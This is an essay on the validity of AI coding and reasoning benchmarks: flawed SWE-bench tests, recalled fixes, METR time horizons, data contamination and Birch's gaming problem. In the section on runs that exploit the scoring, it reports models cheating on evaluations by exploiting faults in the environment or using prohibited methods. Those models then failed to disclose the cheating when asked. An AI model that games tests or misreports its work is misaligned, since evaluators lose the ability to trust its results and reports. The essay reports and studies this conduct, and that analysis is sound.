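Some of the original SWE-bench tests rejected good solutions, so in 2024 OpenAI assigned three experts to review each of 1,699 problems. It kept 500 and called them SWE-bench Verified. Companies soon used this set as a standard measure of programming ability, and by February 2026 the best score was 80.9%.

Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark independently, called the setup realistic and estimated that only 5% to 10% of the problems had errors. The tasks are real, but the scoring rule originally served another purpose, since contributors wrote most of the tests to check one particular change they could already see. Their solutions had also been public for years by the time the models were trained.

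### Correct solutions that fail

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because its o3 model did not consistently solve them in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. They found that 59.4% had flaws serious enough to make the problem extremely difficult or impossible for even the most capable model or person. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the description. For instance, one description covered a single fault in a mathematics library, while the tests covered three.

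One example comes from the pylint project, where a user wanted a diagram tool to read the type labels that programmers add to their code. The contributor who solved this created a function named `get_annotation`, and the tests load a function of that name before they check anything else. The issue never mentions the name, so a programmer who solves the problem with a differently named function fails, while a model that remembers the original fix can pass.

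Guessing the name is an unusual auxiliary demand because programming skill alone is not enough to meet it. Failing such an item is hardly any evidence that a model lacks ability, and passing it may be better evidence of memory than of skill.

The 138 problems were not a random sample, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But the audit found about 82 flawed problems, so at least 16.4% of all 500 are flawed, well above Epoch AI's estimate. If nobody could solve those 82 without inside knowledge, the highest honest score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time. The selection also limited which flaws the audit could find. Problems whose tests accept incomplete solutions would mostly be among those o3 solved every time, which the engineers didn't review.

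### Detecting recalled fixes

OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, requires a parameter named `edit_only` that the issue doesn't specify. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added a parameter of that name in about version 4.1. An experienced Django programmer might know this today, but a programmer working on the issue while it was open could not have known it.

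To see whether other models remembered solutions, OpenAI had GPT-5 question Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and a chat version of GPT-5.2 about every problem. GPT-5 could see the original fix and the tests, and had 15 turns to draw out details. A second model judged how much new information each answer contained. For the worst cases, OpenAI also made sure that GPT-5 hadn't given too much away, and people reviewed the published examples.

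All three models recalled some of the task material. From a fragment of one issue, GPT-5.2 reproduced the fix, including a condition about missing passwords that the fragment didn't mention. Given only a problem's ID, Gemini 3 Flash supplied the changed line and details of the description. Opus 4.5 named the right file and method in another project and quoted a comment word for word. This last example is weaker evidence that a model remembers the solution, because the fix deleted the quoted passage, which any model taking the test can read.

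OpenAI didn't publish the share of problems that each model could recall, so nobody can calculate how much memory raised the scores. A model that can recite a fix when prompted might still have worked it out during the test. The passes on nearly impossible problems are better evidence that memory affected the scores, since skill alone doesn't explain them well. OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro.

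### SWE-bench Pro

Scale AI built SWE-bench Pro from longer tasks in both public and private projects. The best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and software engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the withdrawal to July 8, 2026.

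If 30% of the tasks are broken, the top-scoring model, which passed 80.3% of all tasks, must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those passes probably came from tests that check too little and accept incomplete work. The engineers judged this to be the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%. A model could also have guessed or remembered a hidden requirement, although OpenAI had earlier found less recall on SWE-bench Pro than on Verified, and no model produced a complete fix word for word.

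Some models also copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes, and Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark for that reason, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Epoch AI prevents such copying on SWE-bench Verified by deleting everything recorded after the issue and cutting off the internet, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, which now labels that benchmark "Flawed".

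OpenAI attributes the faults to the source of the tasks. Contributors and maintainers often discuss an issue at length before they agree on a change, and the written issue includes only part of what they decided. A model given only the issue doesn't see that discussion. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new tasks specifically for testing models. These tasks would be somewhat less realistic but fairer, which seems a good trade if the benchmark is used to support claims about programming skill.

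### What maintainers would accept

On a real project, a change that passes the tests still needs a maintainer's approval. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared the two standards. Four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 changes written by five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. METR assumed that the maintainers would reject any change that failed the automatic tests.

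The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human solutions and approved only 68% of them, although the projects had accepted them all years earlier. METR therefore divided every approval rate by 0.68, so a model whose changes the maintainers approved 34% of the time would score 50%. The models' scores were on average 35 percentage points lower than their automatic scores before this correction and 24 points lower after it. Even with the correction, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests.

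Some of the rejected changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, which better instructions might prevent. Others broke other parts of the program or didn't solve the issue, despite passing every test. METR doesn't treat the result as a limit on what models can do, because the models had one attempt, while a human contributor would normally get comments and try again. The comparison with people is also weak because the human solutions had already passed one review and the maintainers may have recognised a few.

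The reviewers also looked at 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found valid work for only one issue. This does not necessarily contradict OpenAI's audit, in which many tests rejected correct solutions, because a model can write a bad solution to a problem that also has a bad test. METR's sample also covered only three projects and did not concentrate on the problems that were hardest for o3.

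A SWE-bench score of 60% therefore doesn't mean that a project can give a model its issues and accept 60% of the results. In an earlier METR experiment, in early 2025, experienced open-source developers worked more slowly with AI than without it, even though the best models at the time solved 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified. Like the medical experiment with members of the public, that study measured people and models together.

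### Measuring tasks in human hours

METR's best-known measure doesn't use a percentage. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, collected 170 tasks in software and AI research. The shortest takes a person a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. One of the longer ones is an eight-hour job to speed up a program for testing trading strategies. Professionals attempted most of the tasks against the clock, and the average time of the successful attempts became the task's length. (The researchers used the geometric mean, which a few very slow attempts affect less.)

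A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. The researchers run the model several times on each task and fit a curve, which can be written as

p(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

where t is the length of the task for people, h is the time horizon, and β shows how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 50%. The table works this out for an invented model with a horizon of 2 hours and β = 0.6.

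| Length of task for people | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 30 minutes | 77% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 23% |

The same model would reach 80% success only on tasks of about 24 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found a similar ratio in real models, and found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that GPT-4 had a horizon of 4 minutes in 2023 and that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 was 12 hours.

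A 12-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, on the assumption that tasks that take people longer are also harder for models. It doesn't mean that the model works unattended for 12 hours, since models usually finish a task several times faster than people do.

### Whether human time tracks difficulty for models

The assumption that tasks which take people longer are also harder for models holds fairly well overall for METR's tasks. The logarithm of human time explained about 80% of the variation in the models' average success rate. The assumption could easily have failed to hold, since a computer can sort ten thousand names in a fraction of a second, while a person would need days.

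METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) instead estimated the shape of this relationship from the results of 26 models on 228 tasks from a later version of the test. Their curve predicted results left out of the fitting more accurately than METR's did. It was close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat, meaning that half-hour tasks were only slightly harder for models than two-minute ones.

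A rise in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore takes much less improvement than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. Lee gives OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, a horizon of 40 minutes. Most of the rise from GPT-4 to o1 falls in the flat stretch, so that part of the chart probably overstates how much models improved. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

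Length is also a poor predictor of whether a model will solve a particular task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Something other than length must explain these differences. One factor may be what Kwa and colleagues call messiness, which includes a lack of clear feedback or a situation that changes during the work. Models did worse on messier tasks than on less messy ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both.

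The hours also depend on whose time the researchers measure. On issues from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The models' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times. A task that METR rates at two hours therefore takes a capable newcomer two hours, but might take an employee who knows the project 20 minutes.

Human times for long tasks are uncertain. In January, METR (2026) had measured times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the others. The measured times also exclude failed attempts, and in the 2025 study only 286 of the 558 attempts at the longer sets of tasks succeeded. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the scale is based on a very small and unrepresentative group of people. This objection matters most at the top of the scale, where current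 models are. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and METR warns that any value above 16 hours is unreliable.

### Runs that exploit the scoring

An employer can usually assume that a professional programmer whose code passes the tests tried to solve the problem, but this assumption is no longer safe for models. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that in some runs the model exploited faults in the test environment or used prohibited methods. METR calls this cheating and detected it more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. The time horizon estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted those runs.

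| Treatment of the runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust.

METR usually counts runs in which the model bypasses the task as failures, which suits a customer who wants to know how often the model will do the work honestly. But the model might have been able to solve some of those tasks properly, so the resulting estimate of 11.3 hours may understate its ability. Harding and Sharadin define a capability as something a model would reliably succeed at if it tried, and a run that bypasses the task shows little about that. Counting the runs as successes credits the model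 with work it didn't do. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that were most useful for estimating the ability of a model this strong.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. It based this on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, so the time horizon contributed little to the judgement. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

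Other models have behaved similarly to GPT-5.6 Sol. In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a study of models on hacking exercises in which a model has to find a hidden string of characters while staying within set limits. AISI reports that every model it tested tried to break the rules in some runs. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, AISI tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and GPT-5.4 tried to break the rules in 14.1% of its runs. The rate did not consistently rise or fall with capability, which AISI takes as a sign that the details of training matter a great deal.

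Attempts to cheat don't always succeed, so these rates don't measure how far scores are inflated. They do show that testers have to look for cheating, and AISI found two convenient methods unreliable. When asked afterwards, models often failed to mention what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning also frequently left it out. AISI reviews the records of its runs before it publishes a capability result. As far as it knows, no undetected cheating has affected those results, but its count would not include any method the reviewers missed.

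New, private tasks protect a benchmark against recalled solutions but not against flaws in the environment, which a model can exploit even on a task it has never seen.

### Benchmark hours and working hours

Data from AI companies now allow a rough check of benchmark results against real work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimated that its agents completed 46% of the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses such figures to argue that METR's chart greatly exaggerates what AI can do in practice.

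However, the two sets of hours may be for different kinds of workers. If OpenAI's estimates are for employees who know its code, and outsiders would need 5 to 18 times as long, a task of two to four hours would count as 10 to 72 hours on METR's scale, and the figures would roughly agree. Naam is still right about how people read the chart, because a manager who hears "12 hours" will think of a day and a half of an employee's time.

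OpenAI's breakdown by type of work is a more serious problem for the time horizon. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. These differences are much larger than the 11-point gap between the two task lengths. A model's record on a particular kind of work is therefore a better guide to whether it can do that job than its time horizon.

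METR has begun to add longer and more open-ended tasks to its own test, in an update published on November 20, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). One task asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Such tasks have no hidden tests for a model to remember or exploit, but they need human judges, whose decisions can be inconsistent. The maintainers, for example, turned down almost a third of the solutions that their projects had already accepted.

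## What training on human-written material does to the inference

GPT-5.2 used a parameter name that the task description never mentioned, probably because its training data included the original fix. A leaked solution is the simplest way for training data to let a model pass a test without having the capacity being tested. A model may also have practised one type of task so heavily that it does well on the test and on little else. Or it may have learned from human text to produce the outward signs of a capacity, which in people usually come from the capacity itself.

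A model may pass an essay question on contract law because its training data included that question with a good answer, because it trained on thousands of other exam questions about contracts, or because it writes in the style that examiners associate with people who understand contracts. Each explanation needs a different check, and deleting leaked questions from the training data addresses only the first.

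### Why deleting leaked items isn't enough

Developers usually look for leaked test items by comparing strings of text. OpenAI, for example, searched GPT-4's training data for 50-character matches with test items. Such searches miss reworded items. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) measured how often such items appear in the published training data of Olmo 3. They looked for "semantic duplicates", training examples that are worded differently from a test item but teach a model enough to solve it.

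They found at least one duplicate for every item in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the items in CodeForces, a set of competition programming problems. The best single filter removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates. All the filters together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates. Finding duplicates for every MBPP item is less alarming than it sounds, since one of the exercises is to flatten a nested list, which any large collection of Python code will contain.

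Training on duplicates of some benchmark items can also raise accuracy on the rest. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on exact or reworded copies of half the items in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning about stories. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on each half. It did not change on a related test of detective stories, but Olmo 3 scored near chance there, so that test may have been too hard to show an improvement. The training answers came from a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, which probably accounts for part of the gain on MuSR.

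Even a perfect filter for leaked test items would not remove the effect of practice. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes checking 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 benchmark items for matching text and similar meaning. Whatever the check found, those tasks still give a model practice at the kind of command-line work that one of the benchmarks tests. Practice can also be less direct. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes choosing web documents for their similarity to benchmark examples and keeping the top 10% of the text, none of which has to contain a test item.

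### Equal practice before testing

Researchers can't remove practice on the test task from a finished model, but they can give every model more of it. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compares this approach to altitude training. Runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage at the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is 2,340 metres above sea level. The organisers didn't ban such training afterwards, and other athletes took it up.

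The researchers tested 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. They estimated the lead of newer models with

A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

where A is accuracy, C is the computing power used in pretraining, c is the point at which scores start to rise above the chance level r, and α is how fast they then rise. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal computing power. It was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

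They then trained all the models on the same material, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' lead nearly disappeared on both benchmarks because the older models gained much more from the extra training, with some rising from chance level.

Leaked items might still have explained the original lead, so the researchers also varied the format. The completion format omits the list of options, and the model's answer is the option it assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. The table shows the difference between newer and older models in percentage points.

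| Benchmark | Completion format | Multiple choice | Multiple choice after equal practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.8 | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| ARC Challenge (science questions) | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |

The questions were the same in both formats, so if the newer models had memorised more answers, they should have led in the completion format as well. They seem to have been better at multiple choice rather than more knowledgeable. This isn't conclusive, because a model might recall an answer only in the format where it read it. But *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) also found that answering in a particular format is partly a separate skill. The model it tracked became competent at completing factual sentences after 70,000 training steps and at multiple choice after 99,000, and it took far longer to learn to judge whether a statement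 is true.

The GSM8K result is harder to interpret. Skill at choosing between lettered options is an auxiliary demand in a test of knowledge, so equal practice makes the multiple-choice comparison fairer. But children learn to solve word problems by practising them, so a newer model that had practised more may really have been better at school mathematics. In that case, the 600,000 further problems would have let the older models catch up. Scores after equal practice show how well models can learn a task, rather than how well they could already do it.

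A company that plans to train a model further may find it more useful to know the model's potential to learn. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) gave 61 models the same amount of training for each of 24 benchmarks before testing them. Agreement between the benchmarks' rankings, measured by Kendall's τ, rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks put a pair of models in the same order with probability (1 + τ) ÷ 2, which rose from 76% to 88%. The study required 1,464 fine-tuned models, none with more than 14 billion parameters. The method also requires access to a model's parameters or to a service for training it.

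Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, extended the idea to reasoning models. They trained each model on one solved problem and then on the benchmark's questions without the answers, rewarding it for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts. Before this training, versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model further trained for reasoning outscored the base model by 27 points on average. Afterwards the lead was almost gone, though a version trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 stayed ahead.

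Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning come from familiarity with the task. That is plausible, since one solved problem can't teach much mathematics. But the base model then practised on the whole benchmark, so it may have learned to reason better in the process. On a set of clinical cases, the same procedure raised base models from poor scores to about the level of doctors, which suggests that a low score can also reflect a lack of practice rather than a lack of ability.

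### The gaming problem

In 2022, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine said that the company's language model LaMDA might have feelings. The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch discussed the case in an essay for *Aeon*. In a passage reproduced by YFile (2023), they point out that LaMDA's training data contain a great deal of information about which descriptions of feelings people find believable. A model that learns to write what a person might write will tend to produce believable descriptions of feelings whether or not it feels anything, and without intending to deceive anyone. In another passage, quoted by LSE (2023), they add that persuading users that it is sentient could help a non-sentient system achieve many objectives.

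If a mouse behaves as though it has feelings, Birch says in IEEE Spectrum's *Worry About Sentient AI—Not for the Reasons You Think*, nobody has to worry that it knows everything people find persuasive. Built In's *Testing for Sentience in AI* gives two rival explanations for the usual markers of sentience in a language model, which are that the system is sentient or that it has learned how to persuade us. Both predict the same words, so the words are little evidence for one over the other. Andrews and Birch consider a model that keeps returning to its own feelings whatever the prompt, even when asked for advertising copy. That would be harder to explain as imitation, since people don't write advertisements that way.

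According to SelfAwarePatterns' *The edge of sentience in AI*, Birch distinguishes sentience from intelligence. The argument changes when having a capacity means being able to achieve something. A person can say "I'm in pain" without being in pain, but can't keep giving the right product of two new eight-digit numbers without some way of multiplying, because an answer that successfully imitates the right one is itself right. The gaming problem is therefore no objection to a proof that passes a checker.

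It does apply to tests that score how an answer looks. An essay can sound as if its writer understands contracts and still give advice that would lose the case, and a hurried examiner or a language model acting as judge may not notice. Personality questionnaires are even closer to the original problem because they ask for self-descriptions.

Testers also treat one achievement as a sign of another, as when they take a correct definition of a haiku as a sign that the model can recognise one. They can check the second achievement directly, in this case by showing the model some poems. But more behaviour of the same kind wouldn't settle whether a model is sentient, so Birch would look for markers in the underlying computation.

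### Probable answers and familiar mistakes

Training to predict text can also affect how well a model uses a capacity it has. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), by McCoy and others, studied how models' accuracy depends on the probability of a task, its input and its correct output. One task was decoding a shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "stay here" becomes "fgnl urer". The decoding procedure is the same for every message, so the content shouldn't affect accuracy. Yet according to *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and only 13% when it was an improbable sequence of words.

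A test made only of ordinary sentences would have overstated GPT-4's ability to decode, because the model could guess part of the message. People guess too, and would probably catch more of their mistakes in a sensible sentence, but someone with a pencil can also decode nonsense. GPT-4 still had some ability to apply the cipher, since its 13% accuracy on improbable sequences is far above what guessing could achieve. Current models can write and run a short decoding program, which should make the probability of the message almost irrelevant.

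The effect matters for altered items, whose right answers are often improbable as text. A model may work out that a character can see the popcorn through the bag and still write the ending that such stories usually have. Researchers could test for this with control items that need the same improbable answer but almost no reasoning. If the model fails those too, its failure on the altered item is weak evidence that it lacks the capacity.

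Models also repeat people's mistakes, as Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk found with the wrong answers that students choose most often. These shared mistakes do not show that the models think as students do. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 cents, although it costs 5. Psychologists often explain this as a quick intuition that people fail to check. A model that answers "10 cents" might have done something similar, or it might be repeating words that follow the puzzle on many pages in its training data.

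Both explanations predict the mistake, so it is weak evidence for either. This ambiguity arises in false-belief tests, where people and models both favour the old location after the word "thinks". Better evidence would come from new puzzles whose tempting wrong answer appears in no text, or from changing the suspected process inside the model and seeing whether the mistakes change. Such evidence bears more on how a model works than on what it can do.

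### Tracing answers to the training data

If developers publish a model's training data, researchers can search it for test material, as Kouwenhoven and colleagues did for the false-belief passages, and can also use the search to sort test items. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) searched C4, a public collection of web text, to separate grammar items whose key phrase appeared there word for word from items whose phrase didn't. Small models became accurate first on the items whose phrase appeared in the data, and later on the others. A pass early in training could therefore come from reproducing the training text, while a later pass on the same item could reflect a more general rule.

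Searching for matching meaning takes much more compute than searching for matching words. Spiesberger and colleagues needed about two days on eight high-end chips to convert 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining data into a searchable form. At that rate, the full set could take up to 200 days on the same chips. Even then, a search shows only that a document was available, not that it affected an answer.

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tried to measure that effect. The exact method would be to delete a document, train the model again and compare the answers, which is far too expensive to do for millions of documents. They estimated the result with an influence function,

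influence of x = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

where θ stands for the model's parameters and f for the log probability of its answer. ∇L(x, θ) describes how document x pushes the parameters during training, H⁻¹ adjusts for how the training loss curves around them, and ∇f(θ) describes how the answer responds. A positive result means that the document made the answer more probable.

The researchers ranked 5 million documents by their influence on two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as finding the slope of a line between two points. For the smaller model, the 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the mathematical ones. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero.

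Documents that influenced the models' answers to one slope question also tended to influence their answers to the others, even though the numbers were different. Many of these documents explained how to calculate a slope, in code or in a formula. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models were applying procedures learned from worked examples rather than retrieving stored answers.

The zero for the larger model is weaker evidence than it looks. Its mathematical questions involved slopes and linear equations, and a keyword search of part of the 5 million documents found hardly any answers to such questions, so few could have ranked highly. The smaller model's 20 arithmetic questions were a better test because the documents contained answers to individual steps for 13 of them. Those answers had little influence. The pattern shared between questions is even better evidence, and control questions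 that looked similar but needed no reasoning mostly didn't show it.

The study also covered only 2.5 billion tokens of the training data. Ranking all the training data for a single question would take about as much computing as training the model. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that rarer, more influential documents could lie outside their sample, though it would be odd for a model to depend on rare documents to do small sums. The questions were ones the models could answer reliably, so the result doesn't show how they handle hard problems.

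### Models that have never read about a subject

Researchers can also control the data before training. Telling a modern model to behave as if it were 1930 doesn't reliably remove what it learned about later events (*Time Machine Experiments*, 2026), so several teams have trained models from scratch on old text. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists model families with cutoffs from 1913 to 2024. One of the largest, talkie (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026, *Introducing talkie*), has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931.

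Text from before 1931 contains no programming languages, so talkie also shows how a model performs on a subject missing from its training data. Levine and colleagues gave talkie and smaller models of the same kind a few example Python functions and asked them to write new ones, with 100 attempts per problem. The models solved some problems, but far fewer than models with the same design trained on web text. Every correct program was either a single simple line or a small change to an example. In the best case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving letters five places forward, and talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

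Levine and colleagues think this suggests that talkie understands inverse functions, but a one-character change, with 100 attempts allowed, is weak evidence for that. Still, talkie is very unlikely to have been repeating Python from its training data, so even a modest success shows some ability to use an unfamiliar notation. Its failures show less, because an educated person from 1930, given the same few examples and no manual, might not do much better.

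*AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026) describes a harder test from physics, in which a model that Michael Hla trained on text from before 1900 was given observations that later led to quantum theory and relativity. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta, but it mostly failed and tended to imitate the language of old physics. This fits a model that has learned the signs of understanding without the understanding itself, although a small model's failure to match Einstein isn't much evidence about larger ones.

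These models are also weak in general, for reasons that have little to do with the missing knowledge. Levine and colleagues found that training on text scanned with conventional software was only 30% as efficient as training on text transcribed by people, or 70% after simple cleaning. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on text up to 1913. It scored 43.3% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, while a modern model with 4 billion parameters scored 77.4%.

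Later knowledge is difficult to keep out of a model trained on old text, because libraries add notes to old books and catalogues misdate some texts. Talkie learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany, so its makers overstate when they claim that such models are free of contamination "by construction". They also used Claude to judge talkie's replies while training it to hold conversations, which brought in modern habits. Luo and colleagues guarded against such habits by building their model's training replies almost entirely from words in the historical source passage.

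### People learn from human text too

The best reply to all these doubts is that people also learn from human text and teaching. A medical student reads textbooks and practises on old examination papers, and we still credit the student with the knowledge. If exposure to human solutions ruled out a capacity, hardly any doctor or mathematician would have one. *Time Capsule of Testable Human Knowledge* (2026) similarly argues that a language model shouldn't lose credit merely for having read past clues from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, since IBM's Watson trained on thousands of them to play it. The paper tests its model on clues broadcast after the training data ended, so the model could not have recalled the clues, though it may have recalled the facts behind them.

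This reply is right that exposure alone doesn't disqualify a capacity. Ruis and colleagues' models seem to have learned slopes much as a pupil does, from explanations and worked examples. But a model's pass is still less informative than a person's. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would read about 3 billion words in 70 years. Talkie's training text, at a cautious half a word per token, is about 130 billion words, or more than 40 such lifetimes, and talkie is small by current standards. A question that forces a student to think may closely resemble hundreds in a model's training text.

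*The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) explains that psychologists who study animals consider an animal's previous training and its familiarity with the equipment, and try to rule out other ways of solving the task before they credit the animal with the skill. The same standard suits language models, and it doesn't require a model to have learned without human help.

Before inferring legal ability from the model's pass on the contract law essay question, evaluators would have to show that it also does well on new questions whose answers it can't have read, as researchers did with newly written mathematics problems. If it has practised on thousands of examination questions, they would also have to show that it has become better at legal work that doesn't look like an examination, such as finding the clause in a real lease that will cause trouble. They would need to check whether its advice is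 correct, since it could sound like a lawyer's and still be wrong.

Outsiders can write new questions and check advice, but they can't find out how much a closed model was trained on each type of task. Its developer could publish the types of task used in training and the number of each, without releasing the data. Testers would then know which types to avoid when they look for evidence of a wider capacity.
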